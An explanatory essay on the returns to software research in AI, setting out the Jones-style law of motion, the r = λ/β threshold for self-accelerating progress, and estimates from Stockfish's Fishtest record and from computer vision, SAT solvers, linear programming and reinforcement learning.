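# Returns to Software Research in AI: How Algorithmic Progress Compounds and How It Is Measured

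## How research effort turns into progress: the model and its threshold

AI systems have improved because developers have bought more and faster chips and because researchers have found ways to get more out of each chip, through better network designs, training methods and data. The returns to software research measure how much software progress a given increase in research effort produces. Economists have long studied the same relationship in semiconductors, crops and whole economies, and they developed most of the theory.

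Unlike crops, AI can take part in the research that improves it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow even as the AI systems doing the research get better. In the simplest model, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on one number.

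### Efficiency, effective compute and effort

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one training recipe takes 100 units of compute to reach some test score and a later recipe takes 25, A has risen fourfold, or two doublings. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out to A doubling roughly every nine months.

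Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. If a laboratory triples its training compute while A rises fourfold, its effective compute rises twelvefold, as if it had used twelve times the training compute with its old algorithms.

Research effort, E, combines all the inputs to research in a given period: people, the compute they use to test ideas and, recently, the labour of AI systems. If a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 150 and its other inputs grow by the same proportion, E rises by half. Laboratories rarely expand all their inputs equally, and experiment compute may need to be treated as a separate input, but the basic model uses a single E.

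### The law of motion

In the economist Paul Romer's model of 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubles its research staff should see technology grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and he modified the model to fit. In the notation that AI researchers now use, his law of motion is

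growth rate of A = (1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and the interest lies in the two exponents.

λ describes how much it helps to have more people working at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. At λ = 0.6 it gives only 2^0.6, or about 1.5 times the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite, found the effect to be fairly strong.

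β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort yields to 2^(−0.5), or about 71 per cent of what it was. Romer's model is the special case of β = 0 and λ = 1, in which ideas never get harder. It's easy to misread β, since it concerns percentage gains. When β lies between 0 and 1, the absolute gain from a year's work still grows as A grows, only more slowly than A itself.

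### Why r counts doublings

Erdil and colleagues solve the equation by moving everything that contains A to one side,

A^(β−1) · dA = θ · E^λ · dt

and then adding up both sides from a start date to a later one:

A(later)^β − A(start)^β = β · θ · ∫ E^λ dt

The integral adds up research effort over the period, with effort at each moment raised to the power λ to account for crowding. Once A has grown far beyond its starting value, the starting term hardly matters, and A is roughly proportional to the integral raised to the power 1/β.

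If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a field that reaches a certain efficiency after its first 1,000 researcher-years will reach four times that efficiency after 2,000 and sixteen times after 4,000. Each doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are 2.

When λ is below 1, the gain from doubling cumulative effort depends on how the doubling happened. If effort has been growing at a steady percentage, then by the time the total has doubled, the current level of effort has doubled too. The crowding-adjusted total has grown by a factor of 2^λ, so A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is again r doublings. If the same group of people instead works for longer, crowding doesn't increase and the gain is 1/β doublings, which is more than r. The phrase "r doublings per doubling of effort" therefore applies when effort is growing, which is a reasonable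 assumption for AI but not always true.

### The growth-ratio shortcut

Few fields have records good enough for fitting the whole curve. But if A and E both grow at constant rates, the left side of the law of motion is constant, so the right side must be constant too. That can only happen if the two terms on the right cancel:

λ · (growth of E) = β · (growth of A), so r = growth of A / growth of E

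If efficiency grows 30 per cent a year while research effort grows 20 per cent a year, r is 1.5. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses the same relation to calculate growth, which in the long run equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort.

The shortcut needs only two numbers, but it can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. If a field's staff has stayed the same size for five years, efficiency still improves because effort keeps accumulating, and the shortcut gives an infinite r. When the staff has doubled in the past year, the new people have added little to the accumulated total so far, and the shortcut gives an r that is too low.

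Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large. When λ is small, much of the progress comes from the passage of time, but the shortcut credits all of it to growth in effort. For the chess engine Stockfish, they get r = 2.4 from the shortcut and about 0.83 from a full statistical fit, so the two methods disagree on whether r is above the threshold of 1.

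The estimate of r also depends on whose work counts as research effort. The number of people working on the leading chess engines, for example, can grow much faster than the number working on all game-playing programs, because it starts from a lower base. Using the narrower count then gives a lower r for the same record of progress.

Even without the shortcut, when A and E rise together smoothly, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, not λ and β separately. A field with heavy crowding where ideas slowly get harder to find would look the same as one with little crowding where this happens quickly.

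### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from the research institute behind the Stockfish estimate, treats this case by letting A stand for the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation yields. With a stock of compute c, research effort is then E = c · A. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

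growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the AI workforce at no extra cost, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easier ideas, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if r equals 1, growth is exponential.

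The table works this out for λ = 0.6, starting from a first doubling that takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, against the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.83 | about 9% longer | 26 months | 15 years |

For r = 1.2, β is 0.5 and each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1. For r = 0.83, β is about 0.72 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.12.

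The differences from one doubling to the next are small. Growth in the top row is still mathematically "hyperbolic", because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total and A goes to infinity after about 15 years. No real quantity does that, so something the model leaves out would limit growth first. But if r were modestly above 1, growth would not look like an explosion for quite a while, and even a value a little below 1 allows a thousandfold gain in 15 years.

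The pace also depends on λ. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last if λ = 1, compared with 7 per cent less if λ = 0.6. The difficulty of separating λ from β therefore matters in practice, because we can use an estimate of r alone to judge whether progress would speed up, but not how sharply.

Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. In this simple case, A affects the flow of new improvements directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the AI workforce, with an elasticity of λ. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the sum of these elasticities to exceed 1, which is equivalent to λ > β. With a fixed human workforce, only the direct effect remains, and acceleration would require a negative β. They report that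 the direct elasticity is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

The threshold depends on some strong assumptions. Epoch AI warns that research also requires experiments, which may not need less compute as software improves, in which case the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. The feedback loop would also be weaker if AI systems did only part of the research. Finally, the derivation assumes that A is efficiency in running AI systems, but much of the available data is about efficiency in training them.

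By contrast, holding hardware fixed makes the threshold harder to reach, because any growth in the stock of compute would add to research effort. Erdil and colleagues analyze an economy that reinvests its output in capital, which also drives research. The threshold there is r + α = 1, where α is the exponent on capital in production, so an r well below 1 can be enough to reach it.

### What "are returns falling?" can mean

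Research productivity is the percentage growth that one unit of effort yields. If β is positive, it falls as efficiency rises, and crowding lowers it further as effort grows. The best-known evidence of this decline comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The OECD's review of the debate found considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant percentage gains.

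Research productivity can collapse even when r is far above 1, as it did in the chip industry. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, chip density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by nearly 7 per cent a year. The shortcut then gives an r of about 5. Falling research productivity therefore does not prove that AI progress must fizzle out.

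The value of r may also change over time. A constant r already allows for ideas getting harder, at a constant rate per doubling. On a log-log plot of efficiency against cumulative effort, a constant r gives a straight line once the starting level stops mattering, and a falling r bends the line downwards, as would happen if a field were nearing a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that the exponents are constant, and they point out that acceleration at one time doesn't guarantee acceleration later. Every estimate of r comes from a past period, so using one to forecast assumes that r will stay constant.

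### The benchmark from economics

Bloom and colleagues' findings for the United States economy are the standard point of comparison. They divide the growth rate of an output by the estimated number of researchers behind it. For the economy as a whole, the output is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, so that higher pay isn't counted as more research.

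According to Asterisk's summary of the results, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. If λ is 1, the data imply a β of about 3.1 and therefore an r of about 0.32. At that r, doubling cumulative research effort would raise productivity by about a quarter, and doubling productivity would take between eight and nine times the cumulative effort.

Erdil and colleagues refitted the yearly data for 1948 to 2014 with a model that allows for random ups and downs, and got an r of about 0.25, which is consistent with the earlier estimate. They also tested whether λ is above zero, meaning whether measured research effort has any effect on productivity, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The two series rise so nearly in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three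 independent observations would. An r of 0.25 to 0.32 is a decent estimate if you already believe that research drives productivity, but the data are only weak evidence that it does.

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, objected to this whole family of models because US productivity growth had held steady since the early 1950s while the growth rate of research inputs had fallen threefold. If productivity growth is r times the growth of research effort, it should have fallen too. Jones responds that rising education and a better allocation of resources have kept US growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute.

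A 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, discussed in Asterisk, presents a newer challenge. It found that American firms get at least as many patents per research dollar as in 1977, and about three times as many "breakthrough" patents, meaning ones whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. On this view, researchers are as inventive as ever, but markets have become worse at spreading what they invent. Patents are an unreliable measure because changes in patent law alter the count. Still, the objection exposes a weakness in using national productivity to measure ideas, since a good seed doesn't raise productivity if no farmer buys it.

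If AI software had the same returns to research as the US economy, Good's explosion would fade almost immediately. At λ = 1 and β = 3.1, each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last, so if the first took one year, the second would take about four and the third about eighteen. Software's returns may differ from those of a national economy, though, and its progress is much easier to measure, because anyone with the old and new programs can run both on the same machine.

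## Computer chess: a long record of both effort and progress

The developers of Stockfish run such comparisons all the time. Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, and is far stronger than any human player. Anyone can read its code and propose a change. According to *Stockfish Progression*, a hobbyist's page on the engine's history, Gary Linscott created a testing platform called Fishtest in early 2013. Volunteers lend their computers to play the changed version against the current one. The platform logs every test, and the project regularly measures how much stronger the engine has become. Erdil and colleagues therefore had daily data on effort and hundreds of measurements of progress, whereas most software fields have only one average growth rate.

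### How Fishtest measures a gain

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a win counting as one and a draw as half. That is 64 per cent for a gap of 100 points and 50.4 per cent for a gap of 3. A single change to a mature engine usually adds a few points at most, so telling a gain from luck typically takes tens of thousands of games, according to Stockfish's official FAQ.

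The thread *Stockfish* on the Open Chess forum records one such change from May 2025, an adjustment to a penalty term. In short games, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the new version won 8,358, lost 8,050 and drew 15,240, a gain of 3.4 points. It then played 177,720 games at six times the thinking time and gained 1.2 points. Fishtest stops a test when the results favour one of two hypotheses, roughly "no gain" and "a small gain", by about 19 to 1, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance.

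Some accepted changes add no strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240820-1851* (2024) lists a code simplification that was tested in 216,168 long games, with 54,561 wins and 54,540 losses. Developers accept such changes if they do no harm, and the tests still count towards the total.

Adding up the gains from individual changes would overstate progress, because a change is more likely to pass its test if it gets lucky. Erdil and colleagues instead use 255 measurements of strength from Stockfish's regression tests, in which the current version plays an earlier release. These tests are 40,000 games long, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020).

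### From Elo to computing time

An engine plays better if its code improves, but also if the old code gets more time to think. This makes it possible to express a gain in Elo as the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. Erdil and colleagues use the formula

efficiency factor = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

so that about 99 Elo points count as one doubling of A. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant to them. It matches a figure in *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish wiki, where a 1 per cent speed-up is worth 1.43 points in long games.

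The value of r depends directly on the constant. If efficiency really doubles k times for every doubling that the formula records, then λ in the law of motion stays the same and β is divided by k, so r rises by a factor of k. In short games a 1 per cent speed-up is worth 2.10 points, and using that conversion would lower the estimate of r from 0.83 to 0.56.

Direct comparisons of old and new versions suggest instead that the formula understates gains in efficiency. *Useful data* reports matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 in which the older version got extra time. With equal time in long games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger, which the formula converts into a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency. But Stockfish 14 still lost by 46 points when it had eight times as long to think, and the page estimates that it would need 16 times as long to match Stockfish 17. That is four doublings,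 while the formula gives fewer than two. If the formula missed the same share of doublings over the whole record, r would be about 2.

The share it misses probably changes over time. In another set of matches on the page, a 20 per cent handicap in thinking time made a difference of 38 Elo points for Stockfish 7 but only 24.5 for Stockfish 15. Each Elo point therefore represents more computing time as the engine improves. A formula that converts Elo to computing time with a fixed constant understates the rate of recent progress, which raises β and lowers r.

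Draws are part of the problem. Top engines of similar strength draw almost every game from a balanced opening, according to Stockfish's FAQ. In its example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but gives a gap of only about 60 points. Testers can get more decisive games by starting from positions that favour one side, but then the result depends on the positions they choose. With a different set of openings, the gap between Stockfish 14 and 17 in long games was 72 points instead of 164, and the formula would give an efficiency gain of 1.6-fold.

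### Fitting the law of motion

Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day. They include failed tests, which is sensible because research effort also goes into ideas that don't work.

The law of motion describes a smooth curve, but the Stockfish record fluctuates and includes a leap in 2020, when developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. In a tournament reported in *Useful data*, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11, which was only 32 points stronger than Stockfish 10. A model with normally distributed noise would give such a leap almost no probability, and fitting that model to the record could distort its other parameters.

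Erdil and colleagues therefore add a kind of randomness that allows for jumps. Between two readings of efficiency at times t₁ and t₂, they treat the quantity

[A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β] / β

as a random draw with

centre = μ · ∫ E^λ dt

width = c · A^(β − β/α) · (∫ E^λ dt)^(1/α)

The integral acts as a research clock that runs faster when Fishtest completes more tests, so both progress and random variation build up more quickly. The constant μ sets the average pace of progress, and c sets the amount of noise. The width includes a power of A so that the noise behaves the same way at every level of efficiency.

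The draw comes from a family called stable distributions. At α = 2 it is the ordinary bell curve, and at lower values extreme results become more common. Erdil and colleagues set the skew to its maximum, so that the jumps go upwards. This fits how software develops, since engineers can discard a change that makes the program much worse but will keep a breakthrough. Even so, leaps like the one in 2020 were rather uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

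They then used maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the observed series of steps most probable. To see how far chance could have moved the answer, they refitted the model to 100 artificial variants of the record, a procedure called bootstrapping. The results were:

- λ = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Twice as many tests per day would raise the pace of progress by about 31 per cent.
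- β = 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth from the same number of tests to about 72 per cent of what it was.
- r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Two standard errors either side of 0.83 give a range of about 0.5 to 1.1. This excludes the 0.25 to 0.32 estimated for the US economy but includes the threshold of 1, which is little more than one standard error above the estimate. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against runaway software progress, which seems about right if the model and the Elo conversion are sound. Bootstrapping measures only the effect of chance within the model, not an error in the conversion, which could move r by more than the width of the range.

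Because λ is low, the difference between the two ends of the range for r has a limited effect on the pace of progress. If AI systems did all the research on fixed hardware, with λ = 0.39 and r = 0.83, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before. With r = 1.1, each would take about 3 per cent less time. In both cases, progress would look nearly exponential for many doublings.

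### Do more tests cause more progress?

An estimate of r means little if the number of tests, the measure of effort here, has no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues therefore compared their model with a version in which λ is zero, so the engine's progress does not depend on how many tests people run. The model with λ estimated from the data fitted significantly better (p = 0.004).

They also fitted both versions to the first 80 per cent of the readings and compared how well each predicted the rest. The version with a free λ did better by 2.79 nats, meaning it gave the later readings about 16 times the probability. That is a small margin for about fifty readings. They deliberately placed the split after the 2020 jump. With an earlier split, both versions would have been fitted to a calm period, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to have slightly fatter tails.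 This is a good reason, but it means they chose the split after seeing the data.

Neither check can establish that tests cause progress. Developers may submit more tests when they have promising ideas, as perhaps happened after NNUE opened up a new line of work. Tests and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. Economists address this problem with an "instrument", something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort. A donation of processors might work if it were unrelated to the state of the engine. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data but found none.

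### Why the growth-ratio shortcut fails

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent a year. The shortcut's r of 2.4 is the ratio of these two rates.

Accumulated tests can account for a great deal of progress even when effort doesn't grow. Suppose Fishtest had run the same number of tests every day for ten years, starting from a very inefficient engine. With β = 0.476, efficiency would be proportional to elapsed time raised to the power 1/0.476, or about 2.1, so it would rise about 126-fold between the end of the first year and the end of the tenth.

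In the fitted model, if tests grow by 23 per cent a year, efficiency can grow by only about 19 per cent a year in the long run. Most of Stockfish's 55 per cent came from accumulating tests from a low starting point, and some came from the leap of 2020. Using the shortcut to forecast the next few decades would mean extrapolating from a catching-up phase.

The fitted value could also err in the opposite direction. Tests per day is a crude proxy for research effort, and errors in a proxy usually pull its estimated effect towards zero. Part of the low λ may therefore come from poor measurement rather than from researchers interfering with each other's work. If so, the estimated r is too low, unless the estimated β is too low as well.

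### The same method on the US economy

For US productivity, the shortcut and the full fit agree well because both series grew fairly steadily. The table compares the two cases, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Stockfish | US economy, 1948–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between readings | about 255 | 66 |
| Growth of output, per year | 55% | 1.41% |
| Growth of research effort, per year | 23% | 5.15% |
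| λ | 0.39 (0.08) | 1.33 (0.82) |
| β | 0.48 (0.07) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| r from the full fit | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.06, if λ is positive) |
| r from the shortcut | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| p-value for "effort has no effect" | 0.004 | 0.13 |

In 6 of the 100 bootstrap runs for the US economy, λ was negative, which would mean that additional research slows progress. The standard error of r was 17.4 with those runs included and fell to 0.06 only after Erdil and colleagues excluded them as unrealistic. They call the evidence that measured research effort drives productivity "remarkably weak", and they think this strengthens the case of critics who had questioned how Bloom and colleagues measured research effort.

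The two US series rise so nearly in parallel that they wouldn't reveal even a large effect, so the weak result doesn't show that research is useless. The Stockfish data has more readings, but its main advantage is that the number of tests has gone up and down while the engine kept improving, which lets researchers compare periods of heavy and light testing at similar levels of efficiency. The same kind of variation would help in estimating the returns to AI research, but an industry whose spending rises every year doesn't provide much of it.

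### How far chess resembles AI research

Each Fishtest test combines a person's idea with a large amount of computing. *Stockfish Progression* gives early totals of over 15,000 tests and 600 years of processor time, or about two weeks of processor time per test. The estimate of r therefore describes what happens when ideas and processors increase together. We can't use it to predict what would happen if AI systems wrote ten times as many proposals for the same number of processors, though most of the proposals would probably wait in a queue.

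The count also doesn't reflect how much computing each test uses. A test that fails early and one that takes 200,000 games both count once. *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, an early forum thread, reported that a long test typically ran on 400 to 600 processor cores. By 2023, the release notes for Stockfish 16 described a platform that could use tens of thousands of cores. That is at least a twentyfold increase, although it compares typical use with peak capacity. Growth of 23 per cent a year would raise the number of tests only about eightfold in a decade. If computing per test increased, total effort grew faster than the number of tests, and r should be lower than 0.83.

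Fishtest also illustrates the warning that better software may not reduce the computing that experiments need. Its games have fixed time limits, so a game takes about as much processor time with an efficient engine as with an inefficient one. Developers could shorten the games, but the results would then be a weaker guide to strong play. For example, Stockfish 14 needed 6 times as long to match Stockfish 17 in short games and 16 times as long in long ones. Efficiency gains have made play stronger without increasing the supply of tests, so chess lacks the simple model's feedback from A to research effort. Comparing Stockfish's r with the threshold of 1 therefore requires the extra assumption that more efficient AI would increase the supply of both experiments and researchers.

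Some of the engine's progress came from work that was not recorded in Fishtest. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Yu Nasu, who had worked on computer shogi (Japanese chess), suggested three techniques that had succeeded there. The release notes for Stockfish 17 describe open data from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine, as essential for training Stockfish's networks. If this outside effort grew faster than the number of tests, the estimate of r is too high. AI laboratories also borrow from each other and from universities, so any estimate based on one laboratory's staff will have the same weakness.

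Ideas are also unusually easy to test in chess. The rules never change, games take minutes, and Fishtest can detect a gain of a single Elo point. AI researchers often have to try an idea on a small model and hope it works on a large one, and they may disagree about which ability to measure. But quick scoring mainly raises θ, the constant in the law of motion that sets the overall pace of research, and r doesn't depend on θ. The narrowness of chess matters more, because a program with one task may run out of large improvements sooner than a field that can move on to new tasks and new kinds of data. In that case, Stockfish's β would be too high for AI. However, the largest improvement in the record came from outside conventional chess programming, seven years after Fishtest began, so it can be hard to predict when even a narrow field will run out of ideas.

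## Image recognition, solvers and game-playing agents: returns from a single growth rate

Without a record like Fishtest's, researchers have to estimate r from a single average growth rate of efficiency and a rough measure of effort. This method is much less reliable than the analysis of Stockfish, and it has produced higher values of r. Forecasters later used the value for image recognition in models of automated AI research.

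### Two measurements of progress in image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified ImageNet images so well that it set off a wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less computing later networks needed to match AlexNet's performance.

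"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much computation it took to train successive networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, which put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of images. The study used open-source versions of the networks and trained them from scratch with mostly standard settings. It calculated training computation as the number of arithmetic operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and by the number of passes through them. The lowest amount needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

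Later networks reduced training computation in different ways. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass through the training data but needed only 8 passes instead of 90. EfficientNet, from 2019, used half as many operations per pass as AlexNet and needed 4 passes.

The factor of 44 depends partly on arbitrary details, such as when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Over seven years, that raises the halving time only to about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also found a halving time of 17 months when they used a stronger network, ResNet-50, as the target. But their method can't measure the progress that made AlexNet possible. They argue that such first-time gains might be worth a factor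 of 100 or more, so they think 44 is probably too low.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, didn't retrain anything. They drew on a dataset of 124 published systems, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted a statistical model to the reported accuracies. Leaving out random error, the model is

accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = constant + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

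Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and D has the same form as C but with the amount of training data in place of compute. The ratio of the two coefficients gives the rate of progress. One year of better algorithms raised accuracy as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to resampled data, they got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

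### Why nine months and not sixteen?

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. An old network can reach an easy target with more computation but may never reach a hard one, so progress looks faster when the target is harder. This is generally true, and in their model the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy on the single best guess to less than a month at 88 per cent. But 60 per cent is already close to the level they give for AlexNet, so the choice of target can't explain most of the gap.

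Their other explanation is that an old network retrained today benefits from modern software libraries, which hides part of the progress since then. But faster libraries mainly save time rather than operations, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. The libraries could still have affected the nine-month figure, because Erdil and Besiroglu inferred some systems' compute from training time and an assumed rate of hardware use.

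Hernandez and Brown mention two biases whose mechanism seems more plausible to me, though perhaps not their size. Their copy of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original, and developers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. Both biases make progress look slower than it was. The two results may not even conflict, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

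Both figures are now historical. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses the 16-month rate as a record of progress in image recognition up to 2019.

### From one growth rate to an estimate of r

Erdil and colleagues used the nine-month figure for vision and found similar averages for three other fields:

- SAT solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula.
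- Linear programming, which finds the best solution to a planning problem whose goal and constraints are all linear.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, for example by playing a game.

As a measure of effort, they counted the unique authors of papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work.

The law of motion has three unknown constants, and random variation adds a fourth, so a single growth rate can't determine them all. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the constants, then shifted probability towards the values under which the observed growth was more likely.

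Their deliberately vague prior gave λ and β each a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range of about 0.08 to 12.7. The resulting prior for r also had a median of 1, with a 90 per cent range of 0.03 to 37.5.

Even one observation rules out much of that range. In vision, a doubling every nine months adds up to a gain in efficiency of about 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2022. The growth-ratio shortcut gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew nearly 600-fold. If authors and efficiency had both grown steadily, the same increase in authors would have produced less than a fourfold gain with an r of 0.2 and a gain of many trillionfold with an r of 5, both far from the 10,000-fold gain.

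| Field and period | Doubling time of efficiency | r from the shortcut | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

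All four medians are above 1. More than three quarters of the probability lies above 1 in vision and reinforcement learning, but only slightly more than half does in linear programming. SAT solvers are the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1, starting at 1.28, although Epoch AI's article on these results describes none of the four estimates as significantly above 1.

The SAT result is weaker than it looks, because its two-year doubling time was inferred rather than measured. Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a 2020 study by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. Actual computers may have sped up less. In a comparison of old and new solvers by Koch and colleagues (2022), which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, hardware became only about 20 times faster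 in two decades, a doubling every 4.6 years. If SAT algorithms only kept pace with that, the shortcut gives an r of 1.8 instead of 4.17, and the interval would probably include 1.

The figure for linear programming comes from the same comparison by Koch and colleagues, who ran new solvers on old machines and old solvers on new ones. Algorithms for ordinary linear programs became about nine times faster, and those for mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, became about 50 times faster. Using the 50-fold gain with the same author count would raise the shortcut's r from 1.5 to 2.7. An earlier benchmark of mixed-integer solvers, which Hernandez and Brown discuss, showed speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, but its designer ran a company that sold one of the solvers.

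The reinforcement learning data, from a 2021 paper by Florian Dorner, measure sample efficiency, or how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level. An agent that learns from fewer games may use more compute per game, so better sample efficiency doesn't necessarily mean less compute. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go about a year later with an eighth of the training compute. That implies compute efficiency doubled about every four months, but the estimate covers only one research group over a short period.

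### What a single observation cannot reveal

A long record like Stockfish's shows whether progress slows when effort stays the same, which an average growth rate can't show. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant pace of progress because their data were too limited to show whether it had changed. The estimates of the separate exponents are therefore imprecise. For vision, β could be anywhere from 0.22 to 4.05 and λ from 0.29 to 6.02.

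The results also depend on the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose its time scale so that steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency would be the typical outcome, and they warn that this choice matters a good deal. The shortcut works when growth is steady, so it isn't surprising that the medians for vision and reinforcement learning almost match its estimates. For Stockfish, the shortcut's estimate was nearly three times too high. With only one observation per field, there is no way to check whether it is also too high for vision and reinforcement learning.

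The intervals also don't allow for errors in the growth rate itself. With the same author count, the 4-to-25-month interval for the halving time in vision would put the shortcut's r between about 0.5 and 3.7, a wider range than the table's 0.82 to 2.42.

Another problem is that the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI systems. Epoch AI points out that the vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement-learning data measure how efficiently agents learn from experience, and it gives more weight to Stockfish. The difference may not matter much for vision, because Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a network at a given accuracy halved every 13 to 15 months, close to their rate for training, though they had far fewer data points.

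### Whose work counts as effort?

The author count for vision includes only people with papers that OpenAlex labels with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so some of the nearly 600-fold growth must come from people who already worked on vision and switched methods. A count of all vision researchers would have grown more slowly and given a higher r. In linear programming, the count probably includes many people who apply the technique, but it leaves out engineers at solver companies who don't publish.

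Money and compute are other possible measures. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites an estimate that the training compute of milestone AI models has doubled about every six months since deep learning took off. The table shows the shortcut's result for each measure. Growth is in log points, where 0.69 a year is one doubling a year.

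| Measure of effort | Growth per year | r if efficiency doubles every 9 months | r if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on vision and deep learning | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| A broader group growing half as fast (hypothetical) | 0.32 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Private investment in AI start-ups | 0.29 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
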